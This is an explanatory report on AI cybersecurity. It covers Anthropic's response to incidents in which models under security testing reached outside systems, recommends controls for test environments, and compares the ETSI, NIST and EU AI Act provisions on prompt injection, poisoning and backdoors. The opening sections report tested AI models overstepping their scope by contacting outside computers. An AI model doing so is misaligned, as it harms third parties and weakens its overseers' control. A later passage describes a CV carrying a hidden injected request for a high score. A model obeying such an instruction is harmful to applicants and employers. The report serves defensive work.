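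Anthropic announced that it would expand its continuous monitoring of test records, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its outside suppliers more rigorously. It was also discussing an independent review in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would have access to all the records.

The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists a temporary halt in AI training, stronger security protocols and organisational changes as Anthropic's response. The summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, could be read to mean that all training stopped. Anthropic's update of 31 August describes a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments.

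### Controls on the test environment

The incidents suggest several controls for anyone who tests a model that can take actions, including a bank that hires an outside firm to attack its AI assistant.

The first control is isolation that testers have verified, since a written statement that a machine has no internet access doesn't prove it. Before each test, a program on the machine should try to reach an outside address that the testers own, by every route the machine might have, and the test should start only if every attempt fails. The program should repeat the check during the test, because someone may change a setting. An unknown flaw can defeat one barrier, as in OpenAI's case, so a second barrier on separate equipment is worth having for the most capable models.

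The bank can't isolate its assistant completely, because the model runs on the provider's computers, but it can block every connection except the one to the provider. It should also check whether the provider's service can search the web or fetch pages, since that would reopen a route to the outside, much as an approved Microsoft service did in EchoLeak.

The test environment should contain no live credentials. OWASP recommends testing with the same permissions as the live system, and a hurried engineer might do this by copying the real keys. The engineer can instead create test keys that grant the same kinds of access but work only on the test machines, so they are useless elsewhere if the isolation fails.

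Targets and data should be synthetic. The bank could fill its test system with 500 invented customers and send their emails to a server that delivers nothing. Testers can give invented companies web addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. A name that merely sounds fictional may belong to someone. Invented letters are usually tidier than real ones, so the bank may miss an attack that depends on a badly scanned page. It could have staff write and scan untidy letters for the test.

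The testers and the owner also need to agree on a scope that lists the systems, accounts and times the test covers, and forbids everything else. The model should get the same list. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if their instructions had clearly stated the scope. Such instructions are easy to add, but a model may ignore or misread them, so the network barrier is still needed.

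Someone has to watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it. But people can't read thousands of records as models produce them, so software should end a run as soon as a machine contacts an address outside the test's scope. False alarms will interrupt some valid tests, for example when a program checks for updates, but repeating a run usually does far less harm than entering a stranger's computer.

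An outside tester's contract should state who verifies the isolation, who watches the logs and who has the power to stop the test. In Anthropic's case, either company could have caught the problem, and Anthropic lists checks that both missed. The contract should also require the tester to report any contact with an outside system within hours and to keep the logs that investigators would need. The owner then notifies the affected organisation directly, with enough technical detail for it to find and repair the damage.

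Anthropic had adopted only some of these controls when it published its July account:

| Control | Status in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Separation from its own sensitive systems and customer data | In place before the incidents |
| Stopping tests when a problem appears | Done by hand on 23 July |
| Notifying affected organisations | Done on 27 July, with no deadline set for future cases |
| Continuous monitoring of test records | Expansion announced |
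| Stricter checks on outside testers | Announced |
| Independent review | Under discussion with METR |
| Checking every internet route before a test | Listed as a missed safeguard |
| Clear scope in the model's instructions | Suggested as a likely fix |
| Automatic stop, test-only credentials, reserved names for targets | Not among the announced changes |

The controls in the last three rows are still proposals. They are ordinary engineering and inexpensive, so a bank could adopt them before its first test. Deciding how realistic a test should be is harder. Testers can't observe what a model would do with internet access if it has none, and a developer that never tests this may find out only after releasing the model. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of when that realism justifies the risk.

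## Standards and law: ETSI EN 304 223, NIST's drafts and the EU AI Act

Most of the controls in the earlier cases are voluntary. They become harder to ignore when a customer writes a technical standard into a contract, a government tells its agencies to use a catalogue of controls, or a law imposes fines. The main texts are the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 from December 2025, two unfinished NIST projects, and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act.

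### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, was developed from a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI, a standards body, issued a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December, after a three-month approval process. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

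ETSI EN 304 223 applies to all AI systems except those that academics build only for research and never deploy. Its 13 principles cover a system's life cycle from design to disposal.

| Phase | Principles | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Assess threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers and system operators, joined by data custodians for 1 |
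| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, joined by system operators for all but 8 and by data custodians for 5 and 7 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | System operators, with information from developers |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers and system operators |
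| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers and system operators, who have to involve data custodians |

A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys or maintains it, and a data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One company can hold several roles. For the assistant that answers Mrs Okafor, the model's provider is a developer and the bank is the system operator. The bank is also a developer, because its engineers built the software around the model, so it has developers' duties even though it rents the model. It is a data custodian too, because it controls the customers' files.

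If the provider finds a threat that it can't resolve, it has to tell the bank, and the bank has to tell its customers. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the bank would have to warn Mrs Okafor that a document in her file could mislead the assistant.

#### "Shall" and "should"

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. EN 304 223 is voluntary, so a "shall" binds only a company that claims to conform or has promised a customer that it will. Of the 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 only a "should". All six provisions on the supply chain contain a "shall", compared with two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring.

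| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Developers who offer an API to outsiders "apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API" | Developers check that outputs don't let users reverse-engineer hidden parts of the model or its training data |
| Training data | Developers "document how they obtained the public training data, where it came from" and how the model uses it | The record gives at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection |
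| Testing | Developers release only systems "tested as part of a security assessment process", and operators test again before deployment | Both use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers share their findings with operators |

ETSI's example of an interface control is a limit on how fast users can query the model. A provider that limited each account would be following the example, but attackers with thousands of accounts can get around such a limit. An assessor might still fail that provider, because the provision calls for controls that mitigate the attack. The standard doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

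The provision on training data is meant to help developers trace poisoned data, which ETSI expects them to discover only after training, if at all. If researchers report that someone altered a web page between March and May, a developer with a full record can check whether it collected the page in those months. However, ETSI only recommends recording the address and date, and a vaguer record might satisfy the "shall" but be useless for such a search. ETSI also requires developers to publish hashes for model components that they share, but not for datasets. A developer could therefore conform without using dataset hashes, the control that stops split-view attacks.

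The testing provisions don't set a number of tries, a range of attacks or a pass mark. Two companion documents help fill this gap. TS 104 216 explains how to assess conformity, and TR 104 128 gives examples of how to apply the provisions.

The standard is stronger on the control that mattered most to the bank. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. The bank's first design, which let the model request any customer's file, would have failed this requirement.

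### NIST's two projects

NIST is adapting two of its widely used security documents to AI. Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. SP 800-53 is the far more detailed catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use.

In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose three priority ratings for each of the framework's outcomes: one for securing AI systems, one for using AI for defence, and one for resisting attackers who use AI. A rating of 1 means high priority, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational", which they distinguish from low.

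One outcome is that an organisation understands and communicates which services it depends on. The draft rates it 1 for securing AI systems, 2 for AI-enabled defence and 3 for resisting AI-enabled attacks. To achieve this outcome, the bank would list the services that rely on its provider's model and tell the teams concerned how the model can fail. Many other entries state only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. This supports OWASP's view that an organisation can extend its existing security programme instead of starting a separate one.

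Megas and colleagues call rating priorities a "subjective exercise" that draws on expertise and observations in the field. A bank may have good reasons to order the priorities differently, as it may with RAND's ranking of components.

The control overlays provide more detail. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one technology or setting by selecting controls, changing their wording or adding guidance, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five overlays, which cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and the work of AI developers.

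The profile helps the bank's managers decide which outcomes to work on first. NIST links those outcomes to controls in SP 800-53, and an overlay explains to engineers how a control applies to their kind of AI. MITRE's SAFE-AI had already applied SP 800-53 to AI, but the overlays will be NIST's own guidance.

The overlays assume that an organisation already has the controls in NIST's moderate baseline, its standard selection for systems where a breach would do serious harm. This keeps the overlays short but leaves out companies that lack those controls. DeepSeek, for example, had a database with no password and would have needed basic security before an overlay. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was reasonable.

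#### What an overlay adds to one control

In January 2026 NIST published an outline of the predictive AI overlay, with 11 controls worked out as examples and a list of others that it might add. One example, SC-07(10), concerns exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information from a system. Companies usually look for exfiltration by checking for large outgoing files or connections to unfamiliar addresses.

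Those checks would miss the broker who copied the bank's loan model, because he was an authorised user and received only 11 probabilities. NIST (2026) extends the control to cases like his.

| Question | SP 800-53 control | What the January outline adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies it? | The moderate baseline leaves it out | Organisations that use predictive AI, during deployment and maintenance |
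| How might information leave? | Across the system's boundary | Also through ordinary use of the application |
| What needs protection? | Information in general | The model's algorithms, data structures and training data, and details that could help an attacker plan further attacks |
| What should tests cover? | Attempts to remove information | Also attackers who introduce data into the model so that they can extract more from it |
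| How often? | The organisation decides | The organisation still decides, based on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system |

The outline also includes codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so an engineer can look up how each attack works. If the bank adopted this version, its testers could pose as a broker and see how closely they could copy the loan model. The outline doesn't specify which remedy the bank should choose, such as rounding or withholding the probabilities. An agency using only the moderate baseline might never have run the test.

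For some controls, the overlay recommends details that the catalogue leaves to organisations. For example, the catalogue tells organisations to scan for vulnerabilities but lets them choose how often. The outline recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. The first two are more useful than a fixed period because they prompt a scan when the system has changed.

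Another example, SI-03(08), is less convincing. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". David C of the UK's NCSC warned against that comparison for language models. The comparison may do little harm for sensor readings, one of the overlay's two use cases. The other is a system that screens job applicants' CVs. If that system used a language model, an applicant could hide a plain-English request for a high score in their CV, and a search for system commands would miss it.

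#### Delays and a new name

Both projects were unfinished in late October 2026. NIST stopped taking comments on the profile on 30 January and held three online working sessions in April and May. The first dealt with revising the priorities and considerations, according to the invitation from NIST (2026). The project's official page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlays have slipped further. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, April to June 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline when it was updated on 20 October. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

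The new names come from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", but doesn't require them to change older documents. NIST renamed the overlays on 20 October, changing their short name from COSAiS to COSIS, and its Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile.

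The order did not change the controls. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing US statute. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Until NIST issues new drafts, engineers need to search under both names to find all the relevant documents. The new name may also mislead, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, while the overlays also cover simpler systems, such as programs that sort CVs.

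*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists consistent terms for AI and the stability of the profile over time among the themes of NIST's January workshop. The draft profile leaves "AI" undefined so that it stays useful as the technology changes. A new legal definition may therefore affect it less than it affects documents that depend on the statute.

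Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. If an injected letter harmed Mrs Okafor, her lawyer might ask why the bank skipped an outcome that NIST rated 1. The bank could reply that the ratings come from a preliminary draft and that NIST expects organisations to adjust them.

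### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, differs from the ETSI and NIST texts because breaking it can lead to fines. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They have to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protection has to include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

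- data poisoning
- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion, in which inputs cause the model to make a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider that fails in its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Companies that only use such a system, which the Act calls deployers, have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system. ETSI notes that developers, as its standard defines them, can be providers under the Act, and that system operators can be deployers or, if they change the system, providers.

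High-risk systems include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and assessing a person's credit, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. If the bank lends in the EU, its loan model is probably high-risk, and the bank is the provider because it built the model for its own use. The assistant that answers account questions isn't used for a listed purpose, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to it. In that case, the article wouldn't cover the highest-scoring threat in the bank's assessment, the letter with a hidden instruction.

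Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This rule covers the theft of a leading company's model weights more directly than Article 15 does.

#### The delay and the missing standard

Article 15 was due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. This gives the bank 16 more months to prepare its loan model.

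Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The Act's requirements are broad, and the EU relies on technical standards to explain how to meet them. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, regulators presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

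EN 304 223 doesn't fill this gap, although it is a European Standard on the same subject. ETSI lists the AI Act only as a background reference and doesn't present the document as a harmonised standard. The bank could use the standard to prepare and could show a regulator what it had done, but conformity would not give the bank the legal presumption.

#### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems and failures in them. In 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment. It offers guidance, not requirements for certification. A company with a certified security programme could use it to choose controls for its AI systems, but its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate wouldn't show how well those systems resist an attack.

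### Which threats the texts cover

The table compares three of the texts. Under ETSI, "required" means a company can't claim conformity without the measure. Under Article 15, it means the law will oblige providers of high-risk systems to act where appropriate. NIST's January outline only recommends controls, and the Cyber AI Profile and ISO/IEC 27090 likewise offer guidance. "In general terms" means a provision covers the threat without naming it.

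| Threat | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST's January outline for predictive AI | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Required, as an adversarial attack | Recommended | Required |
| Indirect prompt injection | Required in general terms | Absent; NIST plans a separate volume on generative AI | Unclear; not named |
| Model extraction | Required for interfaces open to outsiders | Recommended | Required in general terms, as a confidentiality attack |
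| Training-data extraction | Output checks recommended; protection of stored data required | Recommended | Required in general terms, as a confidentiality attack |
| Membership inference | Recommended, in threat modelling | Recommended | Required in general terms, as a confidentiality attack |
| Data poisoning | Data checks and records of public sources required | Recommended | Required |
| Backdoor in a supplier's model | Required in general terms, through risk assessment and repeated evaluations | Recommended in general terms | Required, as model poisoning |
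| Resource exhaustion | Required in general terms | Recommended | Unclear; not named |
| Ordinary breaches | Required | Mostly assumed to be under control already | Required in general terms |
| Stolen weights | Proportionate protection required | Recommended in general terms | Required in general terms |
| A tested model reaching outside systems | Absent, though development environments have to be separate | Separate test environments proposed, without details | Absent |

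Prompt injection is the most surprising gap. ETSI's introduction lists it among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. Whether the AI Act covers it may depend on whether a model that follows an instruction in a letter has made a "mistake". A bank using the model would say it had, but a supplier might argue that the model processed its input as designed, much as NVIDIA argues about entries in the CVE catalogue.

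All three texts predate the July 2026 testing incidents, which may explain why none has detailed rules for containing a model during a security test. ETSI recommends independent testers but doesn't say who should check that their equipment has no internet connection, so the bank would have to specify that in its contract.

### Outcomes without thresholds

Critics can fairly object that a buyer learns little about how well a product resists attack from a certificate of conformity with such texts. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If that means withstanding every attack, no model in the public competition on prompt injection would conform, because each failed at least once. On a looser reading all of them might, although attacks on the weakest succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the strongest.

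NIST's outline lets each organisation define the quality metrics that a model is expected to meet before deployment. A bank could allow at most 1% of prompt injections to succeed, and a careless competitor could allow 20%. Vague requirements are also hard on small companies, which can't tell when they have done enough, whereas a large company can pay specialists to argue that its measures were appropriate.

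The usual reply is that fixed thresholds would soon be outdated, and research on data poisoning supports this. If ETSI's specification of April 2025 had required developers to keep each untrusted source below 0.1% of their training data, a developer could have complied and still been exposed to the attack in the 250-document experiment, which was published six months later and poisoned models with a far smaller share.

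A success rate also depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have passed a 10% limit in the public competition but failed it against the fixed attacks that researchers later used to test CaMeL. Suppliers would adjust their products to whichever test the standard used.

These are good reasons not to write a success rate into a law or a standard that takes years to revise, but much weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because some limits don't depend on the current state of attacks. The bank's assistant should be able to open zero files belonging to other customers, whichever model the bank rents. A standard could also set a deadline for cancelling exposed keys. A deadline of one day would have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM at its first step. It would be easy to check and would not go out of date when a new model appeared.

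Standards could also specify the method of testing and let buyers decide what result is acceptable. For example, ETSI could require suppliers to try each attack at least 300 times, include some attackers who adapt to the defences, and report the upper bound on the success rate. A hospital and a games company could then accept different bounds, but both would know what their suppliers had measured. The extra tests would cost money. The standard would also need rules for selecting attacks, because a supplier might otherwise choose easy ones.

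Article 13 of the AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in its instructions the level of cybersecurity for which it has tested and validated the system. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider still chooses its own level, but a buyer can see it and complain if the system falls short. Two providers' figures will be comparable only if they used similar tests, and a harmonised standard would be the natural place to describe those tests. If the standard isn't ready by December 2027, the bank will have to decide what level is appropriate for its loan model and defend that choice to a regulator.
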